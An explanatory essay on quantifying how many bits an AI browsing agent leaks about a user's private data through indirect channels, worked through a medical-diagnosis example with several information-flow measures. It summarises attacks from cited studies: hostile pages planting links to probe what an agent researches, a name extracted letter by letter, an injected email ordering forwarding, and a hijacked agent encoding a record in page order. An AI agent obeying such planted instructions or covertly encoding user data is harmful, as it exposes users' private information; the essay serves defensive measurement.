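# Measuring how many bits an AI agent leaks through indirect channels

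## Background: how an agent reveals what it knows without sending it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks for a user. Users often give agents private data, including email, calendars and medical files. The agent's actions on the web then depend on that data, and other people can watch those actions. Quantitative information flow, a branch of information theory, offers ways to measure how much an onlooker learns about the data.

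For example, an agent might have a user's medical record in its context, the text that the model reads before each step. The record contains a recent diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, and the user asks for a clinic with a free appointment this month. The agent opens a regional directory of neurologists, then the websites of two multiple sclerosis centres, then an insurer's page on cover for infusion drugs. It never types the user's name or diagnosis, but the user's internet provider can log visits to two multiple sclerosis centres within a minute and easily infer the diagnosis. The diagnosis leaks because the agent would have visited different sites, such as those of headache clinics, if the record had listed migraine.

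The diagnosis in this example is the *secret*, the private information whose leakage we want to measure. We treat it as a random variable with a stated set of possible values. The internet provider is an *observer*, someone who sees the agent's outward behaviour and tries to infer the secret. The *observation* is everything this observer sees during the run: the requests, their order, times and sizes, and the absence of a request.

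### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that tool-calling agents run on. At each turn, a program passes the model the whole conversation so far. The model replies with a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as fetching a page. The program makes the call, appends the result and passes the conversation back to the model. A medical record that enters the conversation at the start is therefore still part of the model's input at the fortieth search.

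In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined the source code and run records of four agents, including Codex and OpenHands. The agents differ in architecture, but all four repeated a cycle of observing, reasoning and acting, in which the fetched pages and the private context together shaped the next request. Leakage can therefore build up over a run. If an agent opens a page because of a diagnosis in its private context, that page contains links that fit the diagnosis even more closely, and the agent may request one of them next.

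### Explicit exfiltration and indirect channels

Most work on agent security deals with *explicit exfiltration*, in which the agent sends the secret itself, plain or encoded, in a web address, form, email or other message. Costa and colleagues give the example of a malicious email in the user's inbox with an instruction to forward the top message to an attacker. If the agent obeys, it sends the private text in a message that an outgoing filter can inspect.

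An *indirect channel* is a feature of an agent's behaviour that depends on a secret, even though no message contains the secret. A small example comes from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes improvements to CaMeL, a design that controls which data an agent may pass to which tool. Suppose the secret is a number, and the agent's program fetches the same harmless page that many times. The requests are identical and contain nothing private, but anyone with the server's access log can count them and learn the number.

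Agents also leak this way when nobody is trying to make them leak. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites and recorded 1,080 runs, using three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Each prompt mixed details the task required with unnecessary ones. One user, for example, has type 2 diabetes, is divorced, lives on $1,000 a month and wants affordable glucose test strips. An agent might type "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into the search bar. Another might type only "glucose test strips" and then click on a filter for divorce party supplies, which a check on typed text would miss. Across the runs, disclosures through clicks, scrolling and navigation outnumbered disclosures through typed text by five to one.

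That ratio counts events and doesn't yet measure how much a shop could work out. The judge was another language model that saw the user's full prompt, with the private details labelled, and the agent's stated next goal, neither of which Amazon has. A stranger may learn little from a click that looks revealing to a judge who already knows about the divorce.

Roh and colleagues also found that removing unneeded details from the prompt raised task success by up to 17.9%, so leaking those details did not help the user. But they did not count the diabetes as a disclosure, because no one can shop for test strips without showing an interest in them.

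### Who sees what

How much a run leaks depends on who observes it. A website's operator sees detailed information about a small part of the run, while an internet provider sees limited information about the whole run. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied what a provider can infer in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*. The research agents they tested contacted 70 to 140 different domains for a single question, far more than a person would in the same time. Using only the domains and the timing of the visits, their attack recovered over 73% of what they call the functional and domain knowledge in the user's prompt. They assumed the user had neither a virtual private network (VPN) nor encrypted name lookups. Either would hide some of this information from the provider, but a VPN's operator could see what the provider would have seen without it.

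The agent's answer can also leak private information if other people read it. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates internal exposure, the private material that an agent draws on while it works, from external leakage, the part of that material that someone can recover from its visible output. An agent may consult the medical record at every step and still publish a comparison of clinics from which nobody could guess the diagnosis. But if the comparison covers only multiple sclerosis centres, readers could guess the diagnosis from that choice.

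| Observer | What this observer sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Every request to its own site, with order and times; text typed into its forms and search bar; clicks and scrolling, if the site runs analytics scripts | Requests to other sites; the user's prompt; the model's reasoning |
| Tracker (an analytics or advertising company with scripts on many sites) | Page views, clicks and scrolling on all sites that carry its script | Sites without the script |
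| Search engine or search service | The full text of each query, with order and times; the results it returned; sometimes which result the agent opened | Pages that the agent reached by other routes |
| DNS resolver (the service that turns site names into network addresses) | The names of the sites that the agent looks up, and when | Individual pages; the size of the traffic; repeat visits for which the computer has stored the address |
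| Internet provider | Network addresses and usually site names; the order, timing and size of encrypted traffic | Full web addresses, page contents and search terms |
| Reader of the agent's published output | The final text and the sources it cites; in some systems also the arguments of tool calls | The browsing behind it |

A leakage figure therefore means little unless it is clear who is observing. In the clinic example, the operator of the neurologists' directory learns that someone wants a neurologist, while the internet provider learns which disease is involved.

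### From the confinement problem to noninterference

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described this problem on shared computers. A customer gives data to a program written by someone else and wants to keep it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the *confinement problem*. The program could write the data to a file that its owner can open, or encode the data in the bill for its services, which the owner must see in order to be paid. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the change in speed. Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel and the load on the machine a *covert channel*, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all".

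An agent's page requests are more like the bill than the machine load, because a request is meant to tell a site which page to send, and blocking it ends the task.

Total isolation, under which the program may call no other program, guarantees confinement, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. He also proposed letting the customer fix in advance everything that goes into the remaining channels, such as the amount of the bill, though he noted that enforcing this could take a lot of resources. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, he suggested a less demanding option, limiting how much the covert channels can carry. This suggestion already contains the idea of a leakage budget, a stated upper limit on leakage about a secret.

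Later writers divided the field by intent. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) explains that in a covert channel the sender leaks on purpose and works with the receiver, while in a side channel the sender is a victim whose normal operation reveals the secret. Work on agents does not always follow this distinction. Liang and colleagues use the term "behavioral covert channels" even though the agent in their setting cooperates with nobody. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, uses "covert" for data hidden inside a message and "side" for leakage through the timing, size or order of messages. "Indirect channel" is the safer term for an agent's revealing behaviour because it applies whether or not the leak is intentional.

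*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced *noninterference*, the strictest demand one can make of a system. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains that one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. The formal test compares a run in which the machine processes every action with a run of the same machine in which all the first party's actions have been deleted. The system fails if the second party can tell the two runs apart.

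The matching test for a browsing agent is to swap the medical record for a different one, leave everything else unchanged, and check that the observer sees the same behaviour. Because language models act partly at random, "the same behaviour" means that every possible observation has the same probability under both records.

A useful agent cannot satisfy noninterference in general, however well it is engineered. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the private data contain, and *data dependent* otherwise. Suppose two patients have different diagnoses that require bookings at different clinics, and the agent makes one booking for each patient. Under noninterference, it must book the first clinic with the same probability *p* for both patients. The patient who needs that clinic gets it with probability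 *p*, and the other gets the right clinic with probability at most 1 − *p*, so at least one of them gets the right clinic at most half the time. With *n* diagnoses and *n* clinics, some patient gets the right clinic with probability at most 1/*n*.

An agent can hide what the user needs more easily when it reads pages than when it books an appointment. It could download the same clinic pages for every user and pick out the relevant ones on the user's machine, so the site operators would learn nothing from its choice of pages. This works for a short list of pages known in advance, but it works badly on the open web, where the agent finds out from one page which page it needs next. An agent that contacts 70 to 140 domains for one question would have to contact the domains for every question the user might have asked to hide the real one.

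The same difficulty arises in much simpler programs. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, gives the example of a password checker. It has to reject wrong guesses, so anyone who guesses wrong learns that the password is something else. A policy that bans all information flow would rule the program out, while one that permits any flow through an approved exit would set no limit on how much leaks. The paper points to a third kind of policy, which allows at most *k* bits to leak per execution.

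### What a bit is

One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose an observer knows only that the user is one of about a million people. A question that splits the group in half leaves 500,000 candidates, the next leaves 250,000, and after 20 such answers one person remains, because doubling 1 twenty times gives 1,048,576. The observer can get these answers by watching the agent. If the agent would open a certain page for only half of all users, seeing it open that page gives the observer one bit about the user.

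In *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues measure leaks from encrypted web traffic by how much each observation narrows the possible values of a secret. On one health site, the sizes of the encrypted packets were enough to show which illness a user had picked from a list. An observation that shrinks the set of possible values to 1/*R* of its size leaks log₂ *R* bits. Successive reductions multiply, so their bits add. Suppose a visit to the neurologists' directory leaves 1/16 of the possible diagnoses, which leaks 4 bits, and a visit to a multiple sclerosis centre then leaves 1/8 of those, which leaks 3 more. Together, the two visits reduce the list to 1/128 of its original length and leak 7 bits. A visit to another multiple sclerosis centre adds almost nothing, because the observer could already have expected it.

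Average leakage can mislead when some answers are much more likely than others. For example, suppose one user in a thousand has a certain disease, and an agent opens a clinic's site only for those users. A visit tells the observer that the user has the disease, which is worth about 10 bits, while the absence of a visit is worth about 0.001 bits. The average over all users is only about 0.01 bits, even though the agent has exposed every user with the disease. Formal measures of leakage differ in how they treat such cases. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) bases its measure on the observer's chance of guessing right in one try.

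Official limits on covert channels, measured in bits per second, have existed for decades. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, classed a channel as "high" above 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and as acceptable for most uses below 1 bit per second. These limits do not carry over to agents, because the secret an agent leaks can be so short that the rate hardly matters compared with the total number of bits. For example, identifying one diagnosis among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, which a channel within the acceptable range could leak in little more than ten seconds.

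### Three causes of leakage

The same visible action can have different causes, and the cause decides which kind of measurement one can trust.

*Ordinary task behaviour* causes the leak in the clinic example, in the shopping runs of Roh and colleagues, and in the research agents that Jeong and colleagues watched. The observer only watches while the agent does its job. An evaluator can run the agent many times on many records, count how often each record leads to each observation, and expect the next run to resemble the earlier ones as long as the model, tasks and websites stay much the same. Averages are informative here, though the caution about rare conditions still applies.

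An attacker who controls a web page can learn what an agent is researching, without receiving any of the user's question, by offering the agent links and recording which ones it follows. Liang and colleagues describe an agent researching why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 among children. On a medical page, it follows a link planted by an attacker to a site with two references, one on clinical outcomes and one on biological mechanisms. The agent chooses mechanisms. The site then offers immune response and pathogenesis, and the agent chooses immune response. By repeating such probes, Liang and colleagues reconstructed the concepts in users' questions with an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean that they found every concept and added no wrong ones. They also tested the attack against four defences, including the label-tracking design of Costa and colleagues, and none lowered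 the score by more than 0.03. Willison (2026) reports a similar attack in which a researcher used links to extract a user's name from Anthropic's Claude letter by letter.

Averages from ordinary browsing don't predict how much an agent leaks under attack. The attacker writes the links, can change them after each answer, and will keep the ones that best distinguish between the possible secrets.

*An agent that encodes on purpose* can leak more, because it is working for the observer too. Metere assumes that a malicious add-on or a poisoned tool result has taken over the agent, and that the attacker knows the defences and chooses an encoding that evades them. For example, a browsing agent could open ten pages that it needs anyway, in an order that encodes part of the medical record. Recorded runs offer little protection, since the agent can behave normally in all of them. Metere aims to make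 the remaining capacity small and to measure it, but does not promise to stop the leakage entirely, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

A hostile page and a deliberately encoding agent therefore both call for worst-case bounds, which are limits that hold whatever the attacker or the agent does. Research on computer hardware explains why the encoding agent is the case to plan for. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) treats the covert channel as the worst case for bandwidth because both ends cooperate. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) notes that a covert channel's capacity is an upper limit for the side channel that uses the same mechanism. Similarly, a limit that holds for an agent trying to leak as much as possible also holds for one that leaks by accident, provided the limit covers every action that the observer could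 tell apart, including clicks on links that a hostile page supplies.

A worst-case limit on leakage can be far higher than what an honest agent reveals. If a directory lists 16 clinics and the agent opens one, an agent that deliberately encodes information in its choice can convey 4 bits. If nearly all users want the nearest clinic, an honest agent's choice conveys almost nothing, but a worst-case budget still counts it as 4 bits.

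## Specifying the leak and choosing a measure

A leakage figure depends on choices that an evaluator makes before the agent runs. The evaluator has to state which values the secret can take, what the observer believes about it beforehand, which observations the observer can tell apart, and how much any agent would have to reveal to do the task. Two evaluators who choose differently can correctly report different numbers of bits for the same agent.

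### What to write down first

In the clinic example, the secret could be the whole medical record or only the diagnosis. A whole record has too many possible values to test an agent on each, so the evaluator needs a shorter list. The list here contains four neurological diagnoses: migraine, epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis (MS). If the evaluator finds only a small leak about the diagnosis, the agent could still leak much more about the user's age or HIV status, which need their own lists.

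The observer's *prior* gives the probability of each value before the run. Health statistics can supply one for diagnoses, and *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) mentions population density maps as priors for a person's location. Other priors are harder to get. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) warns against assuming that all values are equally likely, since people choose some passwords far more often than others.

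The list of observations must have separate entries for any two events that the observer can tell apart. For example, if an internet provider can tell a quick visit from a slow one, those are two observations. The list also needs an entry for a run in which the agent does nothing.

Finally, the evaluator needs a baseline, which is what the task reveals no matter how carefully the agent works. Roh and colleagues set one when they excluded diabetes from their count for a user shopping for glucose test strips. In the clinic example, any agent that finds the user a neurologist reveals that the user probably has a neurological condition. The prior therefore covers only neurological diagnoses, so the leakage figures measure what the agent's clicks add.

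### A channel matrix for one click

Suppose the agent starts on a health portal's neurology page, which links to three outside sites: a directory of neurologists, a headache clinic and an MS centre. The observer is the internet provider, which sees the site the agent opens first. An evaluator runs the agent many times with each diagnosis and records how often it opens each site. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

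| Diagnosis | Prior | Opens directory | Opens headache clinic | Opens MS centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Epilepsy | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MS | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The last three columns form the *channel matrix*, which gives the probability of each observation for each value of the secret. Each row adds up to 1 because this agent always opens one of the three sites. If it sometimes opened none, the matrix would need a fourth column for that outcome.

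The prior probability of diagnosis x is π(x), and the matrix entry in row x and column y is C(x, y). The product π(x)·C(x, y) is the probability that the user has diagnosis x and the agent makes click y. For migraine and the directory, it is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. Adding these products down a column gives p(y), the overall probability of click y. Dividing each product in the column by p(y) gives the *posterior*, the observer's updated probabilities after the click.

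| First click | Probability | Migraine | Epilepsy | Parkinson's disease | MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Headache clinic | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| MS centre | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The provider usually learns little, but in 4% of runs it learns the diagnosis for certain. Those runs include four out of five users with MS. The measures below differ mostly in how much weight they give to that 4%.

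### Mutual information

Shannon entropy measures an observer's uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ π(x) log₂ π(x)

For the prior in the example, it comes to 1.53 bits. The same formula, applied to each row of the second table, gives 1.60 bits after a click on the directory, 0.52 after the headache clinic and 0 after the MS centre. Weighted by how often each click happens, the remaining uncertainty is 1.17 bits. *Mutual information* is the average reduction:

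I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1.53 − 1.17 = 0.36 bits

It is zero exactly when the diagnosis has no influence on the click, which is noninterference.

Work on language models often uses this measure. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) define a "leakage budget" as the mutual information between what an attacker sees in one reply and what the attacker wants to learn, such as a hidden system prompt. They attacked seven models and found that attackers who adapted their queries needed about half as many when each reply leaked twice as much. An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. One who also saw the probabilities the model assigned to its words needed about a hundred, and one who saw the model's reasoning needed a few dozen.

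An average suits that setting because an attacker who sends hundreds of queries collects close to the average number of bits per query. But the formula that Kaneko and Baldwin present as a guarantee does not hold in general. It states that the minimum number of queries needed for an error rate ε is log₂(1/ε) divided by the bits leaked per query. If one reply discloses the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, it leaks 1 bit and the attacker needs only that one query, yet the formula gives a minimum of ten for an error rate of one in a thousand.

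Smith's more basic objection was that a secret can be easy to guess even when the mutual information is small. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reproduces the two programs behind this argument. Both take a secret 8*k*-bit whole number, with all values equally likely.

- The first program outputs the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and outputs 1 otherwise. Its mutual information is about *k* + 0.169 bits.
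- The second program always outputs the last *k* + 1 bits of the number. Its mutual information is *k* + 1 bits.

*Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) works through the 64-bit case, where *k* is 8. The first program leaks about 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first program's output reveals the entire number one time in eight. The second program leaves 55 bits unknown, so a guess succeeds about once in 36 quadrillion tries.

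Fano's inequality, the standard way to turn remaining entropy into a minimum error rate, doesn't fix the measure's problem because its bound can be too weak. For a program that reveals the last 5 bits of a 32-bit number, it guarantees only that a single guess at the number fails at least 81% of the time, although such a guess succeeds only about once in 134 million tries.

### Min-entropy leakage

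Smith therefore started from the guess itself. The *vulnerability* of a secret is the chance that the observer's best single guess is right. Before the run, the best guess is the most probable value:

V(X) = max over x of π(x) = 0.60

After the run, the observer makes the best guess for each observation. The posterior vulnerability is the average chance of success:

V(X|Y) = Σ over y of [max over x of π(x)·C(x, y)] = 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.64

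*Min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, here log₂(0.64/0.60), or 0.09 bits. For Smith's 64-bit programs, it is about 61 bits for the first and 9 for the second, which matches the greater risk of a correct guess with the first.

This measure can also handle a baseline that depends on the secret. Suppose the agent must book an appointment, at the headache clinic for migraine and at a general hospital for everything else, and the provider can see which. The booking alone raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.60 to 0.80, since the provider guesses migraine if it sees the clinic and epilepsy if it sees the hospital. The booking and the first click together raise it to 0.84. The click therefore adds log₂(0.84/0.80), or 0.07 bits, to what the task had to reveal.

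However, min-entropy leakage can miss sensitive information, because it is zero unless the observation can change the best guess. The 2014 paper by Alvim and colleagues gives the example of a test for a cancer that 1 patient in 125 has. The test comes back positive for 90% of patients with cancer and 7% of those without. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, which a patient would want to keep private. But the best guess is still "no cancer" whether the result is positive or negative, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

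The clinic example comes close to this. Its figure of 0.09 bits is small because few users have MS, but the agent exposes most of those who do.

### g-leakage: what a guess is worth

Observers do not value all correct guesses equally. In Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, the evaluator describes the observer's interests with a *gain function* g(w, x), which gives the observer's gain from guess w when the secret is x. The observer picks the guess with the highest expected gain, before and after the run:

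V_g(π) = max over w of Σ π(x)·g(w, x)

V_g(π, C) = Σ over y of [max over w of Σ π(x)·C(x, y)·g(w, x)]

The *g-leakage* is log₂ of the ratio of an observer's best expected gain after seeing the channel's output to their best expected gain before seeing it. If a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

Suppose the provider sells its logs to an insurer that wants to avoid customers with MS, whose drugs are expensive. A correct guess of MS is worth 10 to the insurer, any other correct guess is worth 1, and a wrong guess is worth nothing. Without the logs, guessing migraine earns 0.60 on average and guessing MS earns 0.05 × 10 = 0.50, so the insurer guesses migraine. With the logs, it still guesses migraine after a click on the directory or the headache clinic, and each of these cases adds 0.30 to the average. After a click on the MS centre it guesses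 MS, which adds 0.04 × 10 = 0.40. The total is 1.00, so the leakage is log₂(1.00/0.60), or 0.74 bits, about eight times the leakage to an observer who values all correct guesses equally.

If a correct guess of MS were worth even more, say 100, the leakage would fall to 0.08 bits, because the insurer would treat everyone as an MS patient without looking at the logs. An evaluator who gets a reassuring result from a single gain function may have picked the wrong one.

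Gain functions can also describe an observer who gets several guesses, wants only part of the secret, or benefits from a close guess. Allowing several guesses can distinguish programs that have the same min-entropy leakage. Smith compared the first program above, which reveals the whole number an eighth of the time, with one that always reveals everything except the last three bits, leaving eight candidates. Both have a min-entropy leakage of about 61 bits. An observer with eight guesses always succeeds against the second program but only about an eighth of the time against the first, so the g-leakage for that observer is 61 bits for the second program and 58 for the first.

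Because g-leakage is a ratio, it can hide how much a leak matters. Alvim and colleagues describe a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals one user's password. The leakage is 10 bits whether an observer wants the whole database or any one password. For the whole database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible, while for any one password it rises from about one in a thousand to certainty.

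The 2014 paper therefore also studies *additive* leakage, the posterior vulnerability minus the prior. By that measure, the first observer gains almost nothing and the second gains 0.999. The difference can also be misleading, since a rise from one in a million to 30% matters more than a rise from 40% to 70%. Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only when both the ratio and the difference are large.

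### Min-capacity, a bound for every observer

All the figures so far depend on a prior, and g-leakage also depends on the observer's interests. *Min-capacity* needs only the channel matrix. It is the largest min-entropy leakage that the matrix allows under any prior, and it has a simple formula. Take the largest entry in each column, add them up, and take the base-2 logarithm:

min-capacity = log₂ Σ over y of [max over x of C(x, y)]

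In the example, the column maxima are 1, 0.5 and 0.8. They add up to 2.3, so the min-capacity is log₂ 2.3, or 1.20 bits. The leakage reaches this value when all four diagnoses are equally likely, in which case the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.25 to 0.575.

Alvim and colleagues proved a much stronger result in 2012. Min-capacity is an upper bound on g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function. The proof takes only a few steps. In the formula for the posterior gain, replace each entry C(x, y) with the largest entry in its column. This can only increase the total. That largest entry no longer depends on x, so it moves outside the inner sum, and what remains inside is V_g(π), the gain without any observation. Hence:

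V_g(π, C) ≤ [Σ over y of max over x of C(x, y)] · V_g(π)

Watching the first click therefore cannot increase any observer's expected gain by more than a factor of 2.3. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) uses the same step to prove the bound for observers who guess some function of the secret, such as whether the disease is progressive. Their reward depends on the probability they gave to the right answer.

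The bound is also tight. For any prior that gives every value some probability, the 2014 paper constructs a gain function that reaches the bound by making each correct guess worth the reciprocal of its prior probability. This amounts to a bet at fair odds, where a correct bet on MS pays 20, a correct bet on migraine pays 1.67, and every bet made without information returns 1 on average. An observer who bets after seeing the first click gets back 2.3 on average.

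This suits a specification because its author has to set a limit before knowing who will observe the agent. The observer may be an insurer, an employer or a stalker, each with a different prior and different interests. Alvim and colleagues add that interests can change as knowledge does. Someone's favourite dish may be harmless to reveal today but indicate a disease risk once researchers find a link. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) calls min-capacity "the most robust estimation of leakage" for this reason.

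The bound also covers secrets that the agent never sees. For example, a diagnosis of MS is also evidence about the health risks of the user's siblings. The 2014 paper shows that an observation cannot reveal more about a correlated secret than the capacity of the original channel, whatever the correlation. The first click therefore leaks at most 1.20 bits about a sister's health, even if researchers discover the connection only years later.

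The theorem requires gains to be non-negative. Suppose an employer gains 1 by correctly identifying a worker with MS, loses 1 by accusing the wrong person, and gains nothing by staying silent. Without the click, the employer stays silent and gains 0. With it, the employer accuses someone in the 4% of runs that reach the MS centre, and gains 0.04 on average. The ratio of 0.04 to 0 is infinite, so no finite number of bits bounds it. The additive measure is the appropriate one when observers face penalties for mistakes.

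A *deterministic* agent always makes the same click for the same diagnosis, so its matrix contains only zeros and ones. Every observation that can occur has a column maximum of 1, so min-capacity is log₂ of the number of distinguishable observations. If the agent in the example always opened the headache clinic for migraine, the MS centre for MS and the directory for the other two, its min-capacity would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For deterministic agents, min-capacity also equals Shannon capacity, the largest mutual information under any prior, so both measures give the same worst-case limit.

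No column maximum can exceed 1, so counting observations also gives an upper bound for agents that act at random. Min-capacity covers unknown observers but not changes in the agent, while the bound from counting covers both. The figure of 1.20 bits holds only for the matrix that the evaluator measured. An agent that deliberately encodes information in its first click has a different matrix and can leak 1.58 bits.

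A bound is valid only if the list of observations is complete. Suppose the evaluator records whether the agent opened the MS centre but does not distinguish the directory from the headache clinic. The matrix then has two columns, with maxima of 1 and 0.8, and the min-capacity appears to be log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. The provider can tell all three sites apart, so it can still learn up to 1.20 bits.

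### Leakage from the observation that occurred

Min-capacity makes no assumptions about the observer, but it averages over what the observer might see. The background section described an agent that visits a clinic's site only for users with one rare disease. Its min-capacity is 1 bit, because the observer sees either a visit or no visit. The agent therefore stays within a 1-bit budget while exposing every user who has the disease.

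Saeidian and colleagues make the same point with two channels, each with three equally likely secrets and three possible observations. Both have a min-capacity of 1 bit. In one, every observation singles out a secret as the likeliest, with a probability of two thirds. In the other, one observation reveals the secret with certainty, and it occurs in a sixth of runs. They consider an average guarantee potentially inadequate in areas such as healthcare, and propose measuring each observation separately. Their *pointwise maximal leakage* asks how many times more probable an observation y makes any value of the secret:

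leakage of y = log₂ max over x of [p(x|y) / π(x)]

In the clinic example, the directory leaks 0.69 bits because it makes Parkinson's disease 1.6 times as likely. The headache clinic leaks 0.56 bits. The MS centre leaks 4.32 bits because it raises the probability of MS twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1. Averaging these factors before taking logarithms gives 0.62 × 1.61 + 0.34 × 1.47 + 0.04 × 20 = 2.3, the sum of the column maxima. Min-capacity thus combines a 4% chance of a severe leak with a 96% chance of a mild one. A specification could instead state the two parts separately, for example by requiring leakage below 0.7 bits in at least 96% of runs.

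The drawback is that someone has to know the prior. Side information can also raise or lower the figures. If the provider already knows that the user does not have migraine, a click on the MS centre leaks only 3 bits, because MS was more likely before the click. But a click on the headache clinic now leaks 1 bit instead of 0.56, because epilepsy is the only diagnosis left that could have led to it.

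A monitor that follows an agent during a run also needs to measure how much has already leaked. Subtracting the observer's uncertainty after an observation from the uncertainty before it can give a negative leakage, even when the observer has learned something. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss a secret with three possible values, one with probability 7/8 and two with 1/16 each. The program's output rules out the likely one. The observer now faces an even choice between the other two, so the entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1, and subtraction gives a leakage of −0.33 bits. The directory click also gives a negative leakage, of −0.07 bits.

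Soares and colleagues trace the problem to subtraction, which scores each guess against the beliefs that produced it. Before the output, the observer gave the likely value a 7/8 chance of being right. After the output, the observer knows that value is impossible, so the earlier confidence was misplaced. Soares and colleagues therefore judge both the old guess and the new one by what the observer knows after the run, and define *dynamic leakage* as how much better the new guess does.

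For uncertainty in Shannon's sense, a "guess" is a whole set of probabilities, and the improvement equals a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

dynamic leakage of y = Σ p(x|y) log₂ [p(x|y) / π(x)]

This gives 3 bits where subtraction gave −0.33. In the clinic example, it gives 0.09 bits for the directory, 0.40 for the headache clinic and 4.32 for the MS centre. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each click, is 0.36 bits, which is the mutual information. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the figures for single runs are consistent with the average over all runs. They also caution that it is unclear whether the Shannon version is a good measure of privacy, and their definition allows other gain functions.

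Extra noise can raise the leakage figure for a single run, although it never increases leakage on average. Suppose the true answer to a health query is "no". A first filter adds noise and happens to output "yes", so someone who sees that output guesses wrong. A second filter adds more noise and happens to turn the "yes" back into "no", so someone who sees only the final output guesses right. A monitor that stops the agent whenever a click would leak too much also reveals information by stopping it. In the clinic example, the stop would point to MS.

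### How differential privacy differs

*Differential privacy* is the best-known formal standard for releasing statistics about people. As course slides from Boston University define it, a randomised query Q is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases b₁ and b₂ that differ in one entry and any set S of possible results,

Pr[Q(b₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Q(b₂) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy with δ = 0, changing one person's entry in a dataset can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. An agent working for a single user has no other people's data to mix with that user's, so the relevant version is *local* differential privacy. It requires that replacing the user's whole record with any other change the probability of each observation by at most the same factor.

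The agent in the example fails this test because it opens the MS centre with probability 0.8 for a user with MS and 0 for everyone else, so no finite ε works unless δ is at least 0.8. Yet its min-capacity is only 1.20 bits. Local differential privacy protects rare patients, whom an average can overlook, because it allows no observation that reveals a user's condition, however rarely it occurs and whatever the observer believed beforehand.

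The agent could pass by acting at random part of the time. If it ignores the diagnosis in half of all runs and picks one of the three sites uniformly at random, the largest entry in the MS centre's column is 0.57 and the smallest is 0.17. Their ratio of 3.4 is the highest in the matrix, so ε is ln 3.4, or 1.22. The min-capacity falls to 0.72 bits. But half of the first clicks no longer serve the user, and few users would accept that from an agent that books appointments.

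A limit on ε implies a limit on min-capacity. Every entry in a column is at most e^ε times the entry in any chosen row, and that row sums to 1, so the column maxima sum to at most e^ε. Min-capacity is therefore at most ε nats, or about 1.44ε bits. A limit on min-capacity doesn't imply a limit on ε, as the original matrix shows.

Large values of ε guarantee little in practice. Saeidian and colleagues cite an analysis of Apple's data collection in which the total daily budget could reach ε = 16. With that budget, an observation can be almost nine million times as likely under one input as under another.

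The version for databases also differs from a leakage budget because it limits the effect of one entry. Changing 20 entries can therefore shift probabilities by a factor of e^(20ε). An agent could satisfy it for every line of a medical record and still reveal a good deal about the whole record.

### Which measure to use

Min-capacity is the natural choice for a limit that must hold for an unknown observer, and an evaluator can often bound it by counting. If the secret includes rare and sensitive values, the specification should also limit the leak from any single observation, under a stated prior. Mutual information is useful for comparing agents over many runs, but a low value does not show that any particular user is safe. Converting a tolerated risk into bits and estimating a real agent's matrix from recorded runs are separate problems from choosing a measure.

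| Question | Measure | What the evaluator must know | Result for the first click |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much uncertainty does the observer lose on average? | Mutual information | Matrix and prior | 0.36 bits |
| How much likelier is a correct guess in one try? | Min-entropy leakage | Matrix and prior | 0.09 bits |
| How much does an observer with known interests gain? | g-leakage | Matrix, prior and gain function | 0.74 bits for the insurer |
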